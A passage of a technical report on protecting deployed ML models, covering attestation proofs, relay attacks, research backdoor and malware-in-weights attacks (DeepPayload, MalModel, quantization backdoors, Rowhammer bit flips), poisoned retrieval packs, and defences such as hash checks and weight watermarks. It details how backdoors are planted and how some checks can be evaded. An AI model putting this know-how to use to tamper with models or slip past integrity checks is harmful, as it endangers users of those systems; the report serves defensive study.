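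Every "Holds" in the table depends on assumptions that Aldoseri and colleagues call strong. They assume that an attacker can take over Android only by unlocking the bootloader, which wipes the phone, and never through a kernel flaw while the phone is running. They also assume that nobody can extract keys from the security hardware. They had to model some protocols from public documentation and sample code, so the proofs apply to the protocols as their vendors describe them.

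The team also designed a protocol that could protect a downloaded model. The developer's server checks a Key Attestation report containing its nonce, signs a piece of secret code, and encrypts it so that only the phone's security hardware can decrypt it. The app then verifies the signature with its built-in public key and loads the code. The team used Tamarin to prove that an attacker can neither read the code nor make an honest app on an intact phone load something else. On a Samsung A73, the exchange averaged 2.74 seconds over 100 runs. Another version sends only the decryption key for content already inside the app, which would suit a large weights file. Neither version withstands an attacker who exploits the kernel of a running phone.

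Most other formal work covers different devices. According to Aldoseri and colleagues, Fotiadis and colleagues modelled TPM attestation of equipment such as routers, without considering hostile apps on the same device. Jacomme and colleagues modelled reports from programs that run entirely inside protected hardware, which ordinary Android apps can't do. VRASED, a formally verified combination of hardware and software, is for small microcontrollers.

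### Why a compromised device cannot vouch for itself

An intruder who keeps a copy of the approved model can answer a challenge with the correct H(nonce || model) while running an altered model. Without security hardware, the monitoring service receives the same bytes from a compromised gateway as from an uncompromised one, so it cannot distinguish the two gateways by any test on those bytes.

A more complicated check doesn't help by itself. The intruder's software has the same files and processor as the approved software, so it can compute the same answer to any challenge. The software version of SafetyNet failed for this reason, because its measurements came from Android and an attacker could choose them on a tampered phone. Aldoseri and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 28,000 Android apps by Nguyen Vu and colleagues, which found that attackers could bypass most methods of detecting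 a rooted phone (one whose owner or intruder has full control of Android).

The argument fails if the approved software has something the intruder lacks. With hardware attestation, this is a signing key the intruder can't extract, together with measurements the device made before the intrusion. Software-only attestation relies on the extra time the intruder's software needs to hide itself, which the verifier tries to measure.

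### Attestation by response time

SWATT, an early scheme for small embedded devices, makes the device compute a checksum over its memory in an unpredictable order set by the challenge. To hide a change to the memory, an intruder must check the address of every read and redirect reads of the altered parts to a saved copy of the original. Each check takes almost no time, but the delay accumulates over all the reads.

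Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005), in *Pioneer*, adapted the idea to PCs:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts timing.
2. A short checking function on the PC computes a checksum over its own instructions, using the nonce and details of the processor's state.
3. The verifier compares both the checksum and the response time with the values it expects.
4. If both are right, the checking function hashes the program of interest, returns the hash and starts the program.

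Their prototype used this method to protect a program that looked for changes to the Linux kernel, and it detected every publicly known rootkit for that series of kernels. (A rootkit is malicious software that hides an intruder's presence.)

For the method to work, the verifier must know the PC's exact processor, clock speed and memory delay. The PC must have a single processor, and it must not contact another machine during the check, because a faster machine could compute the answer for it. The checking function must also be the fastest possible way to compute the checksum, or an intruder could substitute a faster one and use the time saved to hide. Seshadri and colleagues chose simple instructions that are hard to speed up, but they had no proof that their function was optimal.

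Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues tested a similar system on 31 identical Windows computers in a company network (*New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*). It detected altered code across ten network links, although hiding the change slowed the attacker's response by only 1.7% on average. The designers aimed for checks of around 100 ms, so the difference would be 1.7 ms. An attacker whose processor ran 2% faster than the verifier believed could make up that time.

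Other attacks avoid the delay. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* presents two, both implemented on commercially available sensors. One uses return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of the device's own code by changing functions' return addresses. The attacker can remove their code before the checksum and use this technique to restore it afterwards. The other attack compresses the original program to make room for malicious code. Kovah and colleagues responded by including return addresses in their checksum, and noted that the compression attack does change the timing.

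*Conqueror* (Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi) points to an attack on Pioneer that exploits how a processor looks up memory addresses. The processor keeps separate address records for instructions and data, and an attacker can make the two disagree, so that the processor runs altered code while the checksum reads a clean copy at the same address. Pioneer also doesn't account for an attacker who runs the whole operating system inside a virtual machine.

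Timing can therefore provide evidence about a compromised device, but only on hardware and networks that the verifier knows very well. A phone that changes its clock speed to save power and is always connected to the internet is poorly suited to this method. The shop gateway has known hardware, but it too has a network connection. Hashing its 4 GiB model from storage takes about 21 seconds, and Pioneer requires the protected program to run without interruption or help from other software, so fall detection would have to stop during each check.

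### Genuine reports from the wrong device

Hardware attestation has a different weakness, which is that a genuine and accurate report can describe the wrong device. In a relay attack, malware on a compromised gateway forwards the verifier's challenge to a clean machine and returns that machine's answer.

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that puts its own egg in another bird's nest. He analysed it in formal logic. Let G be the shop gateway and T a TPM inside the attacker's own machine. His rules for deciding whether to trust a TPM include:

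```
On(T, G) and PhysSecure(G)        →  Trusted(T)
On(T, G) and not PhysSecure(G)    →  not Trusted(T)
G claims to contain T             →  On(T, G)
```

The shopkeeper vouches that nobody has opened the gateway, so PhysSecure(G) is true. Malware makes the gateway report that it contains T. The last rule then implies that T is on G, and the first rule implies that the verifier should trust T. But T is in a machine that the attacker can open, and applying the second rule to that machine implies that the verifier should not trust T. Parno blames the last rule, which repeats the self-report problem by accepting the computer's own report of which TPM it contains, rather than of which software it runs.

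Disconnecting the gateway from the internet doesn't solve the problem. A TPM resists attacks by software, but an attacker with physical possession of T may be able to extract its key in advance and give it to the malware, which could then imitate T offline. Measuring the response time doesn't help either, because TPMs in 2008 took about half a second to sign, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the earth almost four times.

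The verifier needs another source of information about which TPM is in the gateway. Parno considered several:

| Source | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| A dedicated port wired directly to the TPM | Manufacturers would have to agree on new hardware |
| An existing port, such as USB | Malware can redirect messages meant for the TPM |
| A button that starts a trusted program | Also needs new hardware, and the user must press it before connecting the device that does the checking |
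| A digest of the TPM's key printed on the case | An attacker can cover or replace the label |
| Firmware that displays the key after a restart | Many machines protect their firmware too weakly |
| A certificate linking the TPM to a particular machine | The certificate's issuer must first identify the TPM correctly |

He considered the dedicated port the most secure and a printed string of letters and digits the best option that manufacturers might realistically adopt.

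The gateway's vendor has an easier task than the owner of an unfamiliar PC because it can record each TPM's public key at the factory and tell the monitoring service which shop received which gateway. The service can then reject a report from any other TPM. This works only if the record is right and nobody extracts the private key or moves the chip.

The service also has to link the report to the connection that carries the alerts. Otherwise, an attacker could let the real gateway answer challenges while another computer sends false alerts. The gateway can prevent this by including the public key for its encrypted connection in the data the TPM signs. But an intruder who takes over the gateway after start-up can still use the connection and its key.

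Phones are harder because an app's server usually doesn't know in advance which phone should answer. In the Birmingham models, the app's identity provides some protection. An attacker's app on an intact phone can't obtain a report in the honest app's name, and the honest app sends its reports only to its own server. This protection depends on the intact phone's kernel as well as its security hardware. Researchers demonstrated a relay on Android in 2026.

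Privacy can make relays easier. Parno notes that Direct Anonymous Attestation also prevents the verifier from noticing that the wrong TPM signed a report.

### Outside the proof

A proof about a protocol doesn't cover mistakes in the programs that implement it. Tamarin can show that a nonce prevents replay, but a server that doesn't compare the nonce is still vulnerable. The protocol model also represents a certificate check as a single correct operation, whereas a real server has to examine every certificate in the chain and the fields inside it.

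If someone extracts a device's attestation key, the proof remains correct, but its conclusion no longer applies to that device. Aldoseri and colleagues conclude that extracting keys from the security hardware would remove all of attestation's protection. They consider a kernel attack on a running phone less serious because it would probably compromise only that copy of the app.

Software can also change after the device measures it. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) uses return-oriented programming to demonstrate this against DICE, whose keys depend only on digests taken at start-up. The attacker needs a copy of the device's program and a flaw that allows memory corruption.

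*C-FLAT* addresses attacks of this kind by attesting the path a program takes through its code as it runs. This could reveal an intruder who makes the gateway's loader skip a check. It would be less useful against altered weights, because most neural networks perform the same operations in the same order whatever their weights.

Seshadri and colleagues separate three claims about a program: nobody has modified it, the device has started it, and it has run without interference. Even a correct digest of the gateway's weights supports only the claim that the file is unmodified. Before relying on a fall alert, the monitoring service would also need to know that the approved model processed the current video frame and that no other program changed the result. Schemes that prove individual outputs on microcontrollers can supply part of this evidence. They can't show that the camera has a clear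 view, so the device would still produce a valid proof if someone taped a photograph of an empty aisle over the lens.

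## Laboratory attacks on deployed models

An attacker can change what a finished model does without its training data or access to its developer's computers. Researchers have done this by adding operations to packaged models, rewriting their weights, or changing single bits in memory after the models were loaded. They worked mostly with image classifiers, and mostly with phone apps and graphics cards rather than gateways.

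### A hidden branch in a finished model

A backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Earlier methods trained the backdoor into the model, which doesn't work once a developer has frozen the weights for use on phones. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) left the original weights alone and added a second branch to the computation graph.

In this branch, a small neural network called the trigger detector estimates how likely it is that the trigger is in the picture. A conditional module then chooses between the original model's output and one that the attacker fixed in advance. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so Li and colleagues built one from ordinary arithmetic. Let f(x) be the original output for an input x, and t the attacker's output. Let m be 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The altered model returns:

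output = m × t + (1 − m) × f(x)

Without the trigger, this is exactly the original output. With it, the original model still runs, but its answer is multiplied by zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a smart camera that reports trespassers would ignore anyone holding the trigger object. On the shop gateway, the added branch could return "empty aisle" whenever a thief held up a particular card. The detector has 30,625 parameters, which take up about 120 kB at four bytes each and would make the gateway's 4 GiB model about 0.003% larger.

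Li and colleagues trained each detector from five photos of the trigger, which they pasted into 13,394 public images at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. They then asked 30 volunteers to make their own trigger objects and take 12 photos each, some with a trigger and some without. The results varied a lot between triggers:

| Trigger | Trigger photos detected | Detections that were correct | Overall accuracy |
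|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

An attacker's chance of triggering the backdoor with a single photo is closer to 89.3% than to the 93.5% given in the paper's summary, though an attacker in front of a camera can move the object and try again. The 93.5% is the overall accuracy for the best of the three triggers, which also counts ordinary photos that the detector correctly ignored.

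The team also added the branch to five widely used image classifiers. It added 0.2 to 1.3 ms of processing time per image to models that originally took 29 to 192 ms. These times were measured on a server, so they don't show the delay on a phone. Accuracy on 2000 ordinary images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes falsely detected a trigger. A developer who monitored only speed and accuracy could easily miss changes this small.

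### A trial on 116 apps

Li and colleagues then searched 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model for TensorFlow or its mobile version. An automated tool unpacked each app, added the backdoor to its model and rebuilt the app:

| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app still worked with the altered model | 54 |
| The app had protection against repackaging | 34 |
| The tool couldn't decode the model | 18 |
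| The model took something other than colour images as input | 8 |
| The model used an incompatible number format | 2 |

The last three rows mostly reflect the limits of a research prototype. Checks against repackaging were the only effective protection the team found. For example, an app can compare its own signature with the developer's when it starts, and stop if they differ.

Of the 54 apps that still worked, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads. They included payment apps, a banking app and a parental control app. "Worked" means that people could use the app without a crash. The paper demonstrates the trigger in only three apps. A traffic sign app read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". A face authentication app mistook one person for another. An app that reads out banknotes for visually impaired people announced a 20 euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

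The team submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, and none of the programs flagged any of the apps. Most antivirus programs look for suspicious code, and this attack doesn't change an app's code.

### From the researchers' copy to a victim's phone

The trial shows that 54 apps would run a model their developers had never released. The researchers altered copies they had downloaded themselves, so the trial doesn't show that an attacker could get that model onto someone else's phone. A rebuilt app can't replace the genuine one as an update, so the attacker would have to persuade the victim to install it as a new app.

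Li and colleagues suggest two ways to replace a model without repackaging the app. An attacker could swap the model while the app downloads it, or use a malicious app to overwrite it in shared storage. The researchers didn't test either attack at scale, and each depends on another weakness, such as an unprotected download or a badly chosen storage folder.

The trial is fairly realistic, however, when the attacker already has the phone. The 54 apps included an attendance checker and an app that confirms a patient has taken their medication. An employee or patient might want to fool such an app, and on their own phone they would have the same access as the researchers.

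Whether the four measures stop DeepPayload depends on how the altered model reaches the shop gateway. If someone sends it as an update, the signature check on the model package rejects it. If an intruder writes it to the model folder after installation, a load-time hash check can reject it, unless the intruder can also change the loader. Remote attestation reveals an unknown digest if the gateway measures the model. Secure boot alone doesn't help, because its chain of checks doesn't cover the model.

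An attacker who repackages an app can remove its checks as well as replace its model. The 34 apps that resisted had faced an automated tool, not a person determined to disable their protection. A server that requires attestation can still reject the rebuilt app because its signing certificate has changed, but an app that works entirely offline has no such server.

### Altered weights

DeepPayload adds a branch that someone examining the model's graph could spot. TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, changes only the weights. Phone frameworks normally load models in a form that programs can run but not edit or train, so TYPHON first reconstructs an editable version. It then calculates new values for selected weights without training. The altered model can perform badly in general, or work well on ordinary inputs but contain a backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe the principle behind TYPHON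 in their survey.

Huang also led the work on TYPHON, described in the survey as the first practical attack of its kind. The survey includes no success rates, so TYPHON is hard to compare with DeepPayload. According to the survey, the main difficulty is finding the few weights that control a particular behaviour among a very large number that affect one another.

BARWM, another attack in the survey, also leaves the model's structure unchanged. Its trigger is an invisible pattern that differs for each image. This makes the backdoor harder to notice but also harder to use in a shop, because the attacker would have to alter the video digitally between the camera and the model.

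Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *MalModel*, hid malicious software in model weights. Models often store each weight as a 32-bit (four-byte) number, in which the last bytes affect only the finer digits. An attacker can therefore replace the last two bytes of each weight with part of a malicious program, with little effect on the model. For example, a weight might stay between 0.03564 and 0.03589 whatever those two bytes contain. If the attacker replaces the last three bytes, the same weight could be anywhere between 0.03125 and 0.125.

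SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 1.24 million weights, shows the difference. Using two bytes of each weight gives about 2.5 MB of space. Hua and colleagues hid a 2.09 MB malicious program there, and the model's accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 54.85%. A 3.16 MB program required the third byte, and accuracy fell to 0.95%. The four largest of the seven models tested could hold any of the seven malware samples with almost no loss of accuracy. MobileNet and MobileNetV2, which are between those four and SqueezeNet in size, remained usable with samples of up to about 6 MB, but the largest sample, at 9.63 MB, cut their accuracy to 0.2% or less.

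The hidden program can't run by itself, so Hua and colleagues added a trigger detector based on DeepPayload's. They also changed the app's machine learning framework to extract and start the program when the trigger appeared. Their triggers included motion blur and a pair of glasses. Unlike DeepPayload, this attack requires changing the app's code.

The researchers tested the attack on a Redmi Note 9 Pro phone, where the hidden software could read text messages and take screenshots. The paper emphasises that processing an image took at most 39 ms longer, but loading slowed much more. ResNet50, a medium-sized image classifier, took 7.7 seconds to load with the largest sample inside it, up from 0.8 seconds. Users might notice that delay, although the researchers expect that extracting the program in parallel would reduce it.

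The attack worked on 24 of 58 apps from Google Play. None of VirusTotal's 62 antivirus programs flagged the altered apps. When the researchers disguised the same malware with ordinary methods instead, between 7 and 22 of the programs recognised each sample.

Signatures and hash checks can detect a changed model without recognising the attack. TYPHON, BARWM and MalModel all change the model file, so its digest no longer matches, however small the effect on accuracy. On the gateway, a signed package and a load-time check would stop them under the same conditions as they would stop DeepPayload, and attestation would reveal them if it covered the model. Secure boot alone would neither stop nor reveal them. Hua and colleagues recommend that apps verify their models' signatures at runtime, but their attack rewrites part of the app, and an attacker who can do that can also remove the verification.

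### Altered code around an unchanged model

Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, attacked the code that prepares a model's input. They repackaged apps with extra instructions that could, for instance, wrongly resize or rotate an image before it reached the model. The attack succeeded on 261 of 320 apps (81.56%) that used ML Kit, Google's ready-made machine learning tools for phones. This rate isn't directly comparable with DeepPayload's 46.6% because the two studies' apps and aims differed.

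The model would pass both a package signature check and a load-time hash check, because it is still the approved one. But the app's signature covers the altered code, so Android's update check and a server using attestation can catch the rebuilt app, as with DeepPayload. On the gateway, the vendor could protect the input code by putting it on a partition that the secure boot chain verifies. Signing preprocess.json along with the weights would protect the settings in that file, but not the program that applies them.

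### Backdoors that conversion switches on

In some attacks, the harmful behaviour appears only after somebody converts the model. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Al-Sarawi, Abbott and colleagues prepared models whose backdoors had no effect while the weights were 32-bit numbers. They then quantized the weights to 8 bits with the standard tools in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. The converted models responded to the trigger in close to 100% of cases and usually behaved normally without it.

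The attack exploits rounding. Suppose the 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.01. A weight of 0.0149 then becomes 0.01 and a weight of 0.0151 becomes 0.02, so two weights that were almost equal now differ by a factor of two. An attacker who controls the original weights can choose them so that many small rounding errors together produce a backdoor. Tests on the 32-bit model won't reveal the backdoor, because the rounding errors appear only when the model is converted to 8 bits.

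Suppose the gateway's vendor downloads such a model with a valid signature, converts it and installs the result. The signature covers only the full-precision file, so it cannot be used to verify the converted one. If the vendor signs the converted file too, the gateway will accept the backdoor as part of an approved release. The load-time hash check and attestation will also pass because the digest is the expected one, and secure boot does not prevent the attack.

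Evidence about the conversion doesn't help here either. PAL\*M could show that an approved program made the 8-bit file from the published weights, and an outsider might even reproduce the file exactly. Both checks would correctly show that the conversion was faithful, but the attacker had planned for a faithful conversion.

The vendor has a better chance of finding the backdoor by testing the 8-bit model before signing it. The vendor can't do this if each phone converts the model after downloading it, because the 8-bit file doesn't exist until then. If the vendor knows which hardware will run the model, it can avoid this problem by converting and testing the model before shipping it.

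Quantization has the opposite effect on MalModel, because converting 32-bit weights to 8 bits removes most of the space its hidden program needs. Hua and colleagues say that any later change to the weights, such as further training, would also damage the program.

### Bit flips after a successful load

Rowhammer also lets an attacker change a model after every check on its file has passed. Unlike the time-of-check gap, it doesn't require permission to write to the model's memory. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Reading one row very rapidly can drain charge from a neighbouring row until some of its bits flip. An attacker's program can therefore alter another program's data by repeatedly reading its own.

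Flipping random bits rarely does much harm to a model, so attackers search for the bits that would do the most damage. *DeepHammer* (2020) used a search algorithm that accounts for which bits an attacker can flip, and listed the shortest chain of target bits found for each model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Single-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables*, extended the search to models compiled into programs. Earlier attacks had mainly targeted separate weight files. A defence that rechecks only the weights could miss a change elsewhere in a compiled model.

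In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on the memory of a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

One bit can do this much damage because of how the models stored their weights. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits. For an ordinary value, with exponent e and digits d, its size is:

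|w| = 2^(e − 15) × (1 + d/1024)

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to e, so flipping it from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2^16 = 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1311, which can overwhelm the other values in later calculations. Flipping the lowest digit bit of the same weight changes it by only about 0.000015.

These figures don't apply directly to a quantized model. Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by 128 steps, about half its range, so a single weight can't become thousands of times larger. However, quantized models usually store scale factors, which convert the integers back to ordinary numbers. A flip in a floating-point scale factor could affect every weight that shares it.

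The accuracy losses were also measured only on image classifiers. A language model's 16-bit weights can be changed in the same way, but its size and structure are very different, so the 56% to 80% range is a poor guide to what one bit flip would do.

### The limits of error-correcting memory

The GPUHammer attack assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the card repair small errors. Some cloud customers turn it off because it uses memory and can slow the card down. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. It was enough to block the early attacks on graphics cards, which produced few bit flips.

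Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to produce many more. With ECC off, they measured about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and about 378,000 on an A5000. What ECC can do depends on how many flips fall within the same small group of data, which the researchers believe is 16 bytes on these cards:

| Flips in one group | What ECC does |
|---|---|
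| One | Repairs the error |
| Two | Detects the error but can't repair it, and the card stops all running programs |
| Three or more | May "repair" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error |

The team found 387 groups with two flips and 2 groups with three flips in four banks on each of four types of card. They then turned ECC on for the A6000 and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on average. Each error made the card unusable until it was reset. Repeated crashes would be a serious failure for a service such as fall detection, even if the service never returned an altered result.

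The team also gained administrator privileges with ECC on. ECC missed some triple bit flips. It detected double flips, but the card took about 10 ms to stop its programs afterward, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data in that time. An attacker with administrator privileges could edit the model or its loader directly instead of searching for vulnerable weights.

Both teams used workstation cards, and the attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim. This can happen in a data centre where customers share hardware. It's less likely on the shop gateway if the gateway runs only the vendor's software, though an intruder could install a program there. On a phone, a malicious app might be the attacker's program.

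Rowhammer can also flip bits in phone memory. The GPUHammer paper cites attacks on LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and many edge boards, including one that used an Arm processor's built-in graphics unit. It also cites laboratory tests in which bits began to flip after about 4800 rapid activations of a row in LPDDR4, compared with 139,000 in the older DDR3. These results make an attack on a phone's model plausible, but they don't demonstrate one. The attacker would still need to find useful bits to flip, get the victim's weights into a vulnerable part of memory, and defeat that phone's protections.

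None of the four measures, as usually deployed, detects a bit that flips after loading. The package signature was valid at installation, secure boot finished before the attack, and the load-time check read the correct file. A later attestation report would still contain the digest recorded at load time. Rechecking the weights in memory, as AttestLLM does with randomly chosen layers, could catch a flip that persists until the next check. Restarting the gateway would correct the error by loading a clean copy from storage, but it would also erase the only evidence of tampering.

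## Laboratory tests of model checks

Researchers have tested defences that check a model's exact bytes, look for a hidden mark in its weights, run it inside protected hardware, or recheck it as it runs. The tests used phone apps, small computers, desktop PCs, a microcontroller and simulators. Each overhead figure is relative to its own baseline, so a lower percentage doesn't always mean that a defence uses fewer resources.

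### A hash check added to an app

*MMGuard*, a research tool for Android apps, binds an app to its model. When the app starts, it verifies hashes and rejects any model that doesn't match. The tool protected 37 of 43 test apps automatically, and the check took 449 ms on average.

Such a check can catch a malicious app that overwrites a model in shared storage, or a repackaging tool that swaps the model but leaves the app's code unchanged, as DeepPayload's tool did. But like any check inside an app, it fails if the attacker also edits the app's code, which secure boot doesn't protect.

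The delay grows with the size of the model. It matters more on a phone, where users may open an app many times a day, than on the shop gateway, which may load its model once every few months.

### Signed packs on a Raspberry Pi

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* shows how much a signature check can miss. Its signed packs contain reference documents and a search index for a language model to consult, not model weights. But a gateway would check a signed model package in much the same way, so the same kinds of attack apply to models too, even if the timings don't.

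The researchers gave a Raspberry Pi 5 eleven packs: a valid one, nine invalid ones and one with poisoned text. A basic check of the signature and file hashes rejected the three packs with altered files or an unknown signer. It accepted the other six invalid packs, each of which a further rule could stop:

| Pack that passed the basic check | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| An older pack | The sequence number must be higher than the installed one |
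| The current pack, issued again | The sequence number must be higher than the installed one |
| An expired pack | The expiry date must be later than the device's clock |
| A pack built for a different search model | The pack must name the search model on the device |
| A pack signed with a revoked key | The key named in the manifest must not be revoked |
| A pack signed with a revoked key, whose manifest names the current key | The signature must verify with the key named in the manifest |

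A verifier with all these rules rejected all nine invalid packs. The researchers added the last row after finding a mistake in their own code. Their first version accepted a signature from any key in the device's store, but checked revocation for the key named in the manifest. Someone with the revoked key could write the current key's name in the manifest and pass both checks. A gateway vendor could make the same mistake without noticing, because the ordinary test with a revoked key would still succeed.

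The extra rules added almost no time. On the valid pack, the basic check took a median of 4.53 ms and the full check 4.55 ms. An earlier measurement of the basic check gave 4.4 ms. The Pi took 28.8 minutes to process the pack's 950 passages for searching, so it makes sense for a publisher to build the pack elsewhere and for the device only to verify it.

These results assume that an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number and that the device uses the same bytes it verified. The researchers tested neither assumption, and they didn't test secure boot, which would have to protect the verifier and its keys. They work for a company that sells software in this area, but they used open-source software and published their code and data.

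Both versions of the check accepted the poisoned pack because it was signed with the publisher's key. The researchers had chosen 30 questions that a language model answered correctly with the clean pack. With the poisoned pack, the model answered none of them correctly. It gave the attacker's answer to 14 and declined to answer 15.

### The time needed to hash a large model

The gateway's 4 GiB model would take much longer to check than one of these packs. The pack's search index holds 950 lists of numbers. If each list contains 1024 four-byte numbers, the index is about 4 MB, and hashing it in 4.4 ms implies a speed of roughly 1 GB a second. At that speed, the Pi would need about four seconds to hash the gateway's model. This rough estimate leaves out the time to read the model from storage, because the pack was already in memory during the test.

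*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel, proposes hashing a model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. Ordinary SHA-256 can't use a GPU's thousands of parallel units well, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The design therefore splits the model into chunks, hashes them in parallel and combines the digests in a hash tree. If a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the GPU loads and hashes one chunk at a time.

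The paper estimates that a main processor takes several minutes to hash 100 GB, while a graphics processor would take seconds. But it also estimates that a main processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, or 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB, so the graphics processor's advantage depends a lot on which estimate for the main processor is right.

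Taking "several minutes" as three, the paper's estimates suggest these times for the gateway's model. The storage speed is the 200 MB a second assumed earlier:

| Step | Speed | Time for 4 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from flash storage | 0.2 GB a second | 21 s |
| Hashing on the main processor | 0.6 to 2.8 GB a second | 1.5 to 7 s |
| Copying to a separate graphics card | 32 GB a second | 0.13 s |
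| Hashing on the graphics card | More than 1000 GB a second | Less than 0.005 s |

Hashing on a graphics card would save the gateway a few seconds at most, since reading the file takes far longer than hashing it. The saving would be even smaller if the main processor hashed each part of the file while the next part was loading. A data centre with faster storage and much larger models would benefit more.

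The paper also argues that checking and running a model on the same processor closes the time-of-check gap. Its printed PyTorch example leaves the same gap as Thistle's code, because it hashes one copy of the model file and then loads the file again from its path. The example also accepts any file if the caller supplies no signing keys.

The full design relies on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate virtual machines on server processors, and on a planned extension of that protection to graphics cards. In 2025, the paper listed hardware attestation of the check as a future feature. A phone or gateway without this hardware would compute the hash faster but could not prove that the hash program was genuine.

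### A fingerprint in the weights

Some schemes avoid reading the whole model by hiding a mark in it. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepAttest* (2019), wanted to let a device maker prevent customers from running unapproved models on its hardware. Their method has four steps:

1. The maker chooses one or more layers that contain at least 10% of the model's weights.
2. It averages groups of those weights to get a shorter list of numbers, w, and multiplies w by a secret matrix, X.
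3. It trains the model a little more, so that Xw comes close to a fingerprint, f, which encodes a 31-bit code for that device.
4. On the device, a TEE copies in the marked layers, recovers the 31 bits and lets the model run only if all of them match.

The extra training minimises this quantity:

L = L0 + γ × mean squared error(f − Xw)

L0 measures the model's mistakes on its normal task, and γ sets how strongly the fingerprint influences training. The fingerprint had little effect on accuracy. For example, the accuracy of MobileNet, an image classifier, fell from 85.83% to 85.75%.

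The TEE checks the fingerprint when the model starts, when the operating system reports a change to the model's memory, and whenever a timer expires. In the tests, it checked once every 100 images on average. This added 7.2% to processing time on a desktop PC with Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, and 4.4% on a simulated graphics card. These figures are averages over four image classifiers, the largest of them 277 MB. The researchers didn't test a phone or an edge board.

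An unrelated model would almost always fail this check. If its 31 bits behaved like coin tosses, it would pass about once in two billion attempts. Replacing a few weights in an approved model is harder to detect.

### Small edits that keep the fingerprint

Chen and colleagues tested small changes by adding random noise to the marked layers, and even fairly weak noise produced wrong bits. But the fingerprint depends only on averages, so an attacker can change weights without affecting it by choosing changes that cancel out within each average.

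For example, the last layer of an image classifier usually has one column of weights for each possible answer. Let W(i, j) be the weight in row i and column j, and let H be the number of columns. The scheme averages each row:

w(i) = (W(i, 1) + W(i, 2) + ... + W(i, H)) / H

Suppose an attacker swaps the columns for "person on floor" and "empty aisle". Every row still contains the same numbers, so w and the fingerprint stay the same, but the gateway reports a fallen person as an empty aisle. The swap also passes if the mark is in another layer, because the TEE then doesn't read the last layer. Any ordinary hash of the file would reveal the swap.

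Chen and colleagues also protect against such edits by shuffling the weights in storage, so that an attacker can't tell which ones carry the fingerprint, and by using the operating system's reports of memory changes. Neither protection works against an intruder in the kernel, who can watch the software put the weights back in order and suppress the reports. When the researchers consider a corrupted operating system, the scheme relies only on the timer and the fingerprint.

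They also calculated how well shuffling protects against an attacker who overwrites blocks of weights without knowing which weights are marked. With 10% of the weights marked, an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the model escapes detection at most 10% of the time. For the gateway's model, 4% is about 170 MB, whereas the DeepPayload trigger detector took up about 120 kB. An attacker who overwrites a single block has about a 90% chance of missing the marked weights.

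### A watermark in each layer of a language model

*AttestLLM* extends the idea to language models with up to 15 billion weights. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The device maker trains each layer so that its output on certain secret inputs contains a watermark of about 20 bits. The device maker also saves the input each layer would receive, so the TEE can test one layer without running the others.

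The researchers tested the scheme on an eight-core Arm computer running Android 13. By default, the TEE checked a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). This made text generation 8.3% slower on average for models with 8-bit weights and 9.3% slower for those with 4-bit weights. Running the same models piece by piece inside the TEE added 626.3% and 472.8% to generation time, respectively.

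The watermark survives small changes to the weights. This helps a company prove that a copied model is its own, but it is a disadvantage in a tamper check. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers watermarked a small Llama 3 model and then rounded its weights to 4 bits, which altered most of them slightly. Afterwards, 97.19% of the watermark's bits were still correct, and 14 of the 16 layers still passed the check. The finished scheme repairs the damaged bits with a second round of watermarking, but a careful attacker could still look for small edits that leave the bits intact.

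The paper's tampering tests used larger changes. In one, the researchers retrained 4 of the 32 layers in a larger Llama 3 model on chat data, and all four layers failed the check. Across the whole model, 5.94% of the watermark's bits were wrong. If each layer holds a similar number of bits, nearly half the bits in the four altered layers were wrong, about as many as guessing would produce. The result is weak evidence of whether the check would catch an attacker who changes a few well-chosen weights.

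### How often random sampling misses a change

The TEE checks only some layers each time, so even an altered layer that would fail can escape for a while. *AttestLLM* gives a formula for this. Let M be the number of layers, t the number an attacker has altered, k the number checked in each round, and r the number of rounds. The chance of escaping every round is:

P = (C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))^r

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no altered layer.

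For a model with 32 layers, four of them checked per round, the formula gives:

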